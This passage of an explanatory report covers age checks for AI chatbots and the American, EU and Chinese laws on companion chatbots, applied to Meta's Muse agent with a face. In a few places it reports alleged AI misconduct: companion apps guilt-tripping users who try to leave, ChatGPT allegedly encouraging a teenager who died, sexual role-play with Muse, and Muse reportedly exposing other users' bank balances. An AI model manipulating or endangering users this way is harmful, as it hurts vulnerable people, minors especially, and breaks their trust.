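Character.AI went furthest in restricting minors. After lawsuits by parents of teenagers who had died or been harmed, it announced in October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day and then lowered the limit, because cutting off an attached teenager overnight is also risky. Under-18s can still make videos and play through stories with characters. The company says they were less than a tenth of its users, so the decision cost it less than it would cost a company that relies on teenagers.

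OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but treats them differently from adults. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can decide whether the teenager may use ChatGPT Voice. OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs of possible self-harm, but they can't read the conversations. Since January 2026, OpenAI has also estimated users' ages from signals such as the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teen settings, and an adult mistaken for a teenager can have them removed by verifying their age with a selfie or an ID.

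| Product | Minimum age | Limits for minors | How the company checks age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 18 | Adults only | Unclear |
| Meta's AI characters | 13 | Access suspended in early 2026 | Stated birthday and AI estimates |
| Character.AI | 13 in the US | No open-ended chat since November 2025 | AI estimates, with ID or selfie if needed |
| ChatGPT Voice | 13 | Teen settings; parents can switch voice off | AI estimates, with ID or selfie to appeal |
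| Gemini | Under 13 with a parent's permission | Child and teen versions; parents can switch it off | Account birthday and AI estimates |
| Grok | 13 with a parent's permission | Kids Mode, which failed in tests | No effective check in tests |

Google is the most willing to accept young children as users. Parents can let a child under 13 use Gemini through Family Link, Google's system for supervised accounts. Common Sense Media rated both the child and teen versions high risk in September 2025, finding that they resembled the adult product with some filters added. It did approve of Gemini telling children plainly that it was a computer and not a friend, which is easier to say convincingly without a face.

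Microsoft limited its human-faced Portraits to adults, but Suleyman said in October 2025 that he wanted to make an AI that parents would trust their children to use. Parents can use Microsoft's Family Safety settings to block Copilot, as they can any other app.

An adults-only product needs a better age check than one with a good teen mode, because it has no teen mode to protect minors who get past the check. If OpenAI correctly identifies a 15-year-old, that user gets a milder ChatGPT. But if a 15-year-old gets past Muse's age limit, Muse will presumably treat them as an adult, with an adult's freedom to design a companion and spend money. Cole's report of sexual role-play in typed chats with Muse suggests what they could encounter.

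### Do bans and age checks do more harm than good?

Teenagers who can't use a mainstream product may find a worse one. Some evidence for this comes from a study by David Lang and colleagues of internet searches in American states that required pornography sites to check ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 per cent, while searches for one that didn't comply rose by 48 per cent. The data cover adults as well as minors, and many of those adults were probably avoiding the ID check rather than failing it. Even so, the pattern suggests that teenagers locked out of Character.AI may switch to another chatbot rather than stop using them.

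The argument is weaker for Muse. Teenagers have never officially had it, so a ban takes nothing away from them, and a 16-year-old who wants to rehearse an interview can use ChatGPT. People also use many apps because they are already on their phones. A lonely 13-year-old who would never search for an unregulated companion app might well talk to a friendly character that Meta put next to their messages. A ban protects that child even if a more determined one finds another app.

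Privacy is the harder objection, because a company has to check adults too in order to keep out minors, and the checks create records that can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's system and may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

Estimating age from behaviour spares most people from showing an ID, but it misses some minors and wrongly flags some adults. Suppose 10,000 people sign up for an agent and 500 of them are under 18. A system that catches 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults would stop 450 minors and miss 50. It would also ask 475 adults to prove their age, so more than half of the people flagged would be adults. A stricter system would catch some of the 50 missed minors, but many more adults would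 have to prove their age.

For most chatbots, that is a significant loss of privacy for a modest benefit. The loss is smaller for Muse because its adult users already give Meta access to their email and often a payment card, so a one-off age check adds fairly little to what the company could learn about them. Meta could also have an outside firm do the check and pass on only a yes or no. Just asking users for their birthday would avoid that loss of privacy too, but it stops almost nobody, so the check would have to be stricter than that.

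Checks at sign-up don't help when a six-year-old uses a parent's phone. Unlike a typed agent, Muse Voice could recognise a small child's voice and end the call, or at least refuse to buy anything until someone entered a passcode. This would work badly for 16-year-olds, who often sound like adults, and Meta would have to analyse every caller's voice. Asking for a passcode before every purchase would be simpler and would work whoever was speaking.

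## Which rules apply to an AI agent with a face?

Most of the new American chatbot laws apply to "companion" chatbots, so Meta's legal duties to Muse's users depend first on whether Muse is one. No court or regulator appears to have decided this. Lawyers could argue it either way, but the voice and face that Meta added in November make it harder for the company to claim that Muse is only a tool.

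### Is Muse a companion chatbot?

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It matters most for Muse because it lets users sue and defines companion chatbots broadly, by what they can do.

| Phrase in the definition | How it fits Muse | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" | Muse adjusts to its user and can answer aloud | Yes |
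| "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Muse can chat and give personal advice, though Meta sells it for errands | Disputed |
| "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" | Muse has a name, a voice and a moving face | Yes |
| "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" | Muse remembers earlier conversations | Probably |

The statute doesn't define "social needs", so most of the argument would be about that term. The test is only whether a system is "capable" of meeting such needs. When Walter, the widower, stays on the line to talk about baseball, Muse is meeting one of his, whatever Meta built it for. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, concludes that a chatbot can fall under the definition without being designed for companionship, and that some general-purpose chatbots probably do. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, warned before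 the governor signed the bill that it might cover virtual assistants.

Meta's best reply is that this reading is too broad. Almost any fluent chatbot with a memory can listen to someone talk about a bad day, so if that ability is enough, the word "companion" excludes almost none of them. Legislators excluded practical tools, which suggests they didn't want to regulate every assistant. Meta could also argue that a "relationship" requires more than remembering a customer's preferences, such as a dislike of morning flights.

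That is a reasonable argument, but the exclusions help Meta less than it would like. One exclusion covers bots "used only" for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance, or "productivity and analysis related to source information". Meta describes Muse as a productivity assistant, but people don't use it only for that. Wang, for example, asked his for advice about his boss. The phrase about source information also seems to describe a program that searches a firm's documents better than it describes an agent with a face.

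The other relevant exclusion is for stand-alone voice devices, such as simple smart speakers. It doesn't cover phone apps. The Muse Charm is a device, but the exclusion applies only if the product neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke an emotional response, and Meta sells the Charm as a way to carry one's own Muse around. In an earlier analysis, ZwillGen concluded from these limits that the law's duties seem to apply if a system can serve social or emotional needs.

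A plaintiff might also cite Zuckerberg's ambitions. *Regulating AI “Companion Chatbots”* (2026) reports that he pitched "AI Friends" to a conference audience in May 2025. That was a different product, more than a year before Muse, so it is weak evidence about Muse. The statute's wording is a better reason to expect a court to find that it covers Muse. Perkins Coie, another law firm, is more cautious, noting that the line between a companion and a purely functional chatbot may not always be clear. It advises companies to check carefully if their tools adapt to users over time or personalise conversations, and Muse does both.

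### What Meta would owe its users

If SB 243 covers Muse, Meta must disclose that Muse is an AI whenever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. This would rarely affect a call, because users know they are talking to an AI even if they have given it a realistic human face. The recruiter who receives an email from Muse may not know. The law refers to a "person interacting with" the chatbot, which could include her, though legislators were probably thinking of users.

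The duty on suicide is much more demanding, and it protects adults too. Meta couldn't let Muse talk to anyone unless the company maintained a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Meta would have to publish the details and, from July 2027, report the number of referrals every year. Referrals are harder to make by voice, because someone walking with a phone in their pocket won't see a hotline number on the screen. Muse would need to read the number out, and preferably offer to place the call.

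SB 243 adds three duties towards users whom the company knows to be minors:

- telling them that they are talking to an AI
- reminding them at least every three hours to take a break
- taking reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images, or direct suggestions that the minor engage in sexual conduct

All users must also see a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The weakness is that the duties to minors apply only when a company "knows" a user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages owes them to very few people.

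Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. If 10,000 Californians each proved that one violation had injured them, Meta would owe at least $10 million, but a real injury is difficult to show if the violation is a missing web page about the suicide protocol. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said that industry pressure had weakened the law and called it "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

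### California's second law and the age check

California has already replaced part of SB 243 with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, two days after Muse launched. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, and Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after other child-safety groups objected, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The legislature took up many of the same ideas in SB 1119. OpenAI supported the law, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

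Adam's Law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot, so Muse is covered by both laws or by neither. From 1 January 2027, a company must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. Most of those protections begin on 1 July. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies would then have to switch off a chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications by default, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day.

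Those defaults would make Muse nearly useless as an agent for adults, because it would forget a user's insurance claim and couldn't send an alert about a changed flight. Meta therefore has a strong commercial reason to check ages. If it keeps minors out, the law requires little more than a public description of how it does so.

Asking users to enter their birthday probably won't be enough. Under a separate California law, phones and app stores will pass each user's age bracket to apps, and Meta can largely rely on that for people who use Muse through an app. It will need a stronger age check for people who call from a web browser. Eichen and Leong report that the state's proposed regulations accept facial age estimation or identity documents but reject self-declared ages. None of this helps when a six-year-old uses a parent's phone, because the age bracket is that of the account's owner.

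Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who are harmed can also sue, but only over the safety features that a company must provide if it admits minors. A 15-year-old who used an adults-only Muse might be unable to sue under this law.

Adam's Law seems to repeal SB 243's duties towards known minors on 1 January 2027, six months before their replacements take effect. This timing looks like a drafting mistake. If the law does work this way, California will have weaker rules for known minors in the spring of 2027 than it has now.

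### New York's narrower definition

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, exactly a year before Muse Voice came out. Muse has a better chance of falling outside it. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out, New York's definition, unlike California's, refers to a system retaining user history and asking unsolicited questions. Those questions must be about emotions, and the system must be designed to simulate a human-like relationship, whether or not it has a face. Muse remembers things and starts conversations, but a reminder about a gas bill isn't a question about emotions. New York also excludes systems that a company mainly designs and markets to improve efficiency, which is close to how Meta describes Muse.

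An industry group, the California Broadband & Video Association, called California's definition too broad and recommended New York's, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

If the New York law covers Muse, Meta must have a protocol for suicidal users and remind all users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Users can't sue, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which help fund suicide prevention, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

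A second New York law, signed on 28 October 2026 and in force from 1 January 2027, covers only users under 18. It bans a dozen features of companion chatbots, including pretending to be human. *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that building emotional dependency is another. Companies will have to check ages by more than one method, including at least one that doesn't require government ID, and delete the age data afterwards. A violation can cost $25,000. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) adds that a company could also have to shut the chatbot down.

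The law's wording is vague. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, as saying it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A moving face makes this harder to judge. An avatar that looks sad when a teenager describes a bad day might be responding normally, or it might be building the dependency that the law forbids. Meta can avoid this question as long as it keeps teenagers out of Muse.

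### What Washington has done

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI's owner and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and what they do to protect children. The orders were part of an industry study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. A similar study of social media took nearly four years, from December 2020 to September 2024, to produce a report. The chatbot study began a year before Muse existed and doesn't seem to have led to published findings yet.

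Congress has plenty of bills and no agreement. The best known is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify ages. As introduced, it covered chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship or emotional interaction, which gives Meta more room than California's test of capability. Two more bills followed in the summer of 2026:

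- The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would create a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
- A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

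The House passed a package of children's online safety measures by a wide margin on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) notes that it differed from the Senate's versions. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, whose subjects include chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". None of these bills appears to have become law.

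States have acted without Congress. By July 2026, twelve had passed some kind of consumer chatbot law, according to LaCasse, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills for the year. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that this patchwork will burden companies without protecting children much, and prefers transparency and parental controls to age verification. The complaint about complexity is fair, since Muse alone could be classed as a companion in California and a productivity tool in New York. But companies have contributed to the confusion. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) found technology firms trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their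 main products.

President Trump has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but it also directed officials to propose that Congress override them, except for child-safety protections. That exception makes Adam's Law and New York's second law fairly safe from the proposal. SB 243's suicide protocol looks more exposed because it also protects adults.

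### Lawsuits over harm to minors

Courts haven't settled much either. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a chatbot character and died by suicide. The companies asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including one that the app was a defective product.

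The product claim is the part of the case that applies to avatars. If a court treats an app as a product, a plaintiff can challenge its design, including the choice to give it a face. But Garcia and several other families agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on speech.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. The case doesn't appear to have reached a verdict. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults in breach of consumer-protection laws, and that Texas filed its own suit nine days later. Mills also reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August to pay $567 million into a fund for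 teenagers' mental health. That case concerned Meta's social apps, not chatbots, but it shows how much a state can win from Meta over harm to children.

State officials are also investigating Muse itself, over privacy rather than companionship. Montana's attorney general is leading a group of states that want to know whether Muse profiled its users and showed some of them other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). If the reports are right, Meta got into trouble over Muse's access to people's accounts before it did over Muse's face.

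### The European Union and China

Meta opened Muse to EU users on 7 December 2026 (*Meet Muse*, 2026), so the EU's AI Act now applies to it. Under Article 50, a company must design its AI so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It must also mark synthetic sound and video in a form that software can detect. These duties began on 2 August 2026 for new systems like Muse. They apply whether or not a product is a companion, so the argument over "social needs" doesn't arise in Europe.

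The invisible watermark on the avatar's video seems meant to meet the second duty. That duty also covers sound, so Meta would need to mark the voice when a user in Paris makes an audio-only call.

Article 50 also requires a company that uses emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring someone's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include their voice. The rule may well apply if the avatar looks worried because software has detected sadness in the caller's tone, but it probably doesn't if the avatar is responding to sad words. Meta hasn't explained which happens. Its users in Europe have a stronger legal claim to an answer than those in America.

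China has gone further by regulating human-like AI as a category. Its internet regulator published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" interactive services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft covered services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with people through text, images, sound or video. It required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI, prompt a break after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of dependence and let people leave easily. The last requirement would outlaw the guilt-tripping that researchers found in American companion apps when users tried to leave. Meta doesn't offer Muse in China, so the rules mainly show what a government can demand. One drawback is that a company has to monitor how its users feel in order to watch for dependence.

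### Does any rule address the face itself?

Few rules apply specifically to AI agents with a face. In California, a face makes a product more likely to fall under SB 243, but the operator of a talking avatar then has the same duties as the operator of a text chatbot. The law's only clause about images concerns sexual images shown to minors.

Adam's Law comes closer. It will require companies that admit children to stop a chatbot from claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". An avatar could probably still look worried, because a facial expression implies an emotion without claiming one. These companies must also assess the risks of a chatbot's design before they release the chatbot or change it substantially. If Meta offers a Muse for teenagers, that assessment would have to cover the avatar.

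Two other measures suggest where regulation could go. In a letter to AI developers that the Assembly committee quotes, 42 state attorneys general listed "anthropomorphization" among the dark patterns that impair people's autonomy. The letter isn't law, but attorneys general enforce consumer-protection statutes and could test the idea in court. California has also put a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, DanvilleSanRamon reports. That rule does depend on the AI's physical form. It could apply to the Muse Charm if a cuddly gadget sold to adults counts as a toy for children.

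None of these rules covers an adult who approves an email or a purchase more readily because a friendly face suggested it. A prosecutor could try ordinary consumer-protection law if Meta had designed the avatar to win careless approvals, but would first need evidence that the avatar has that effect. Nobody has yet tested whether it does.
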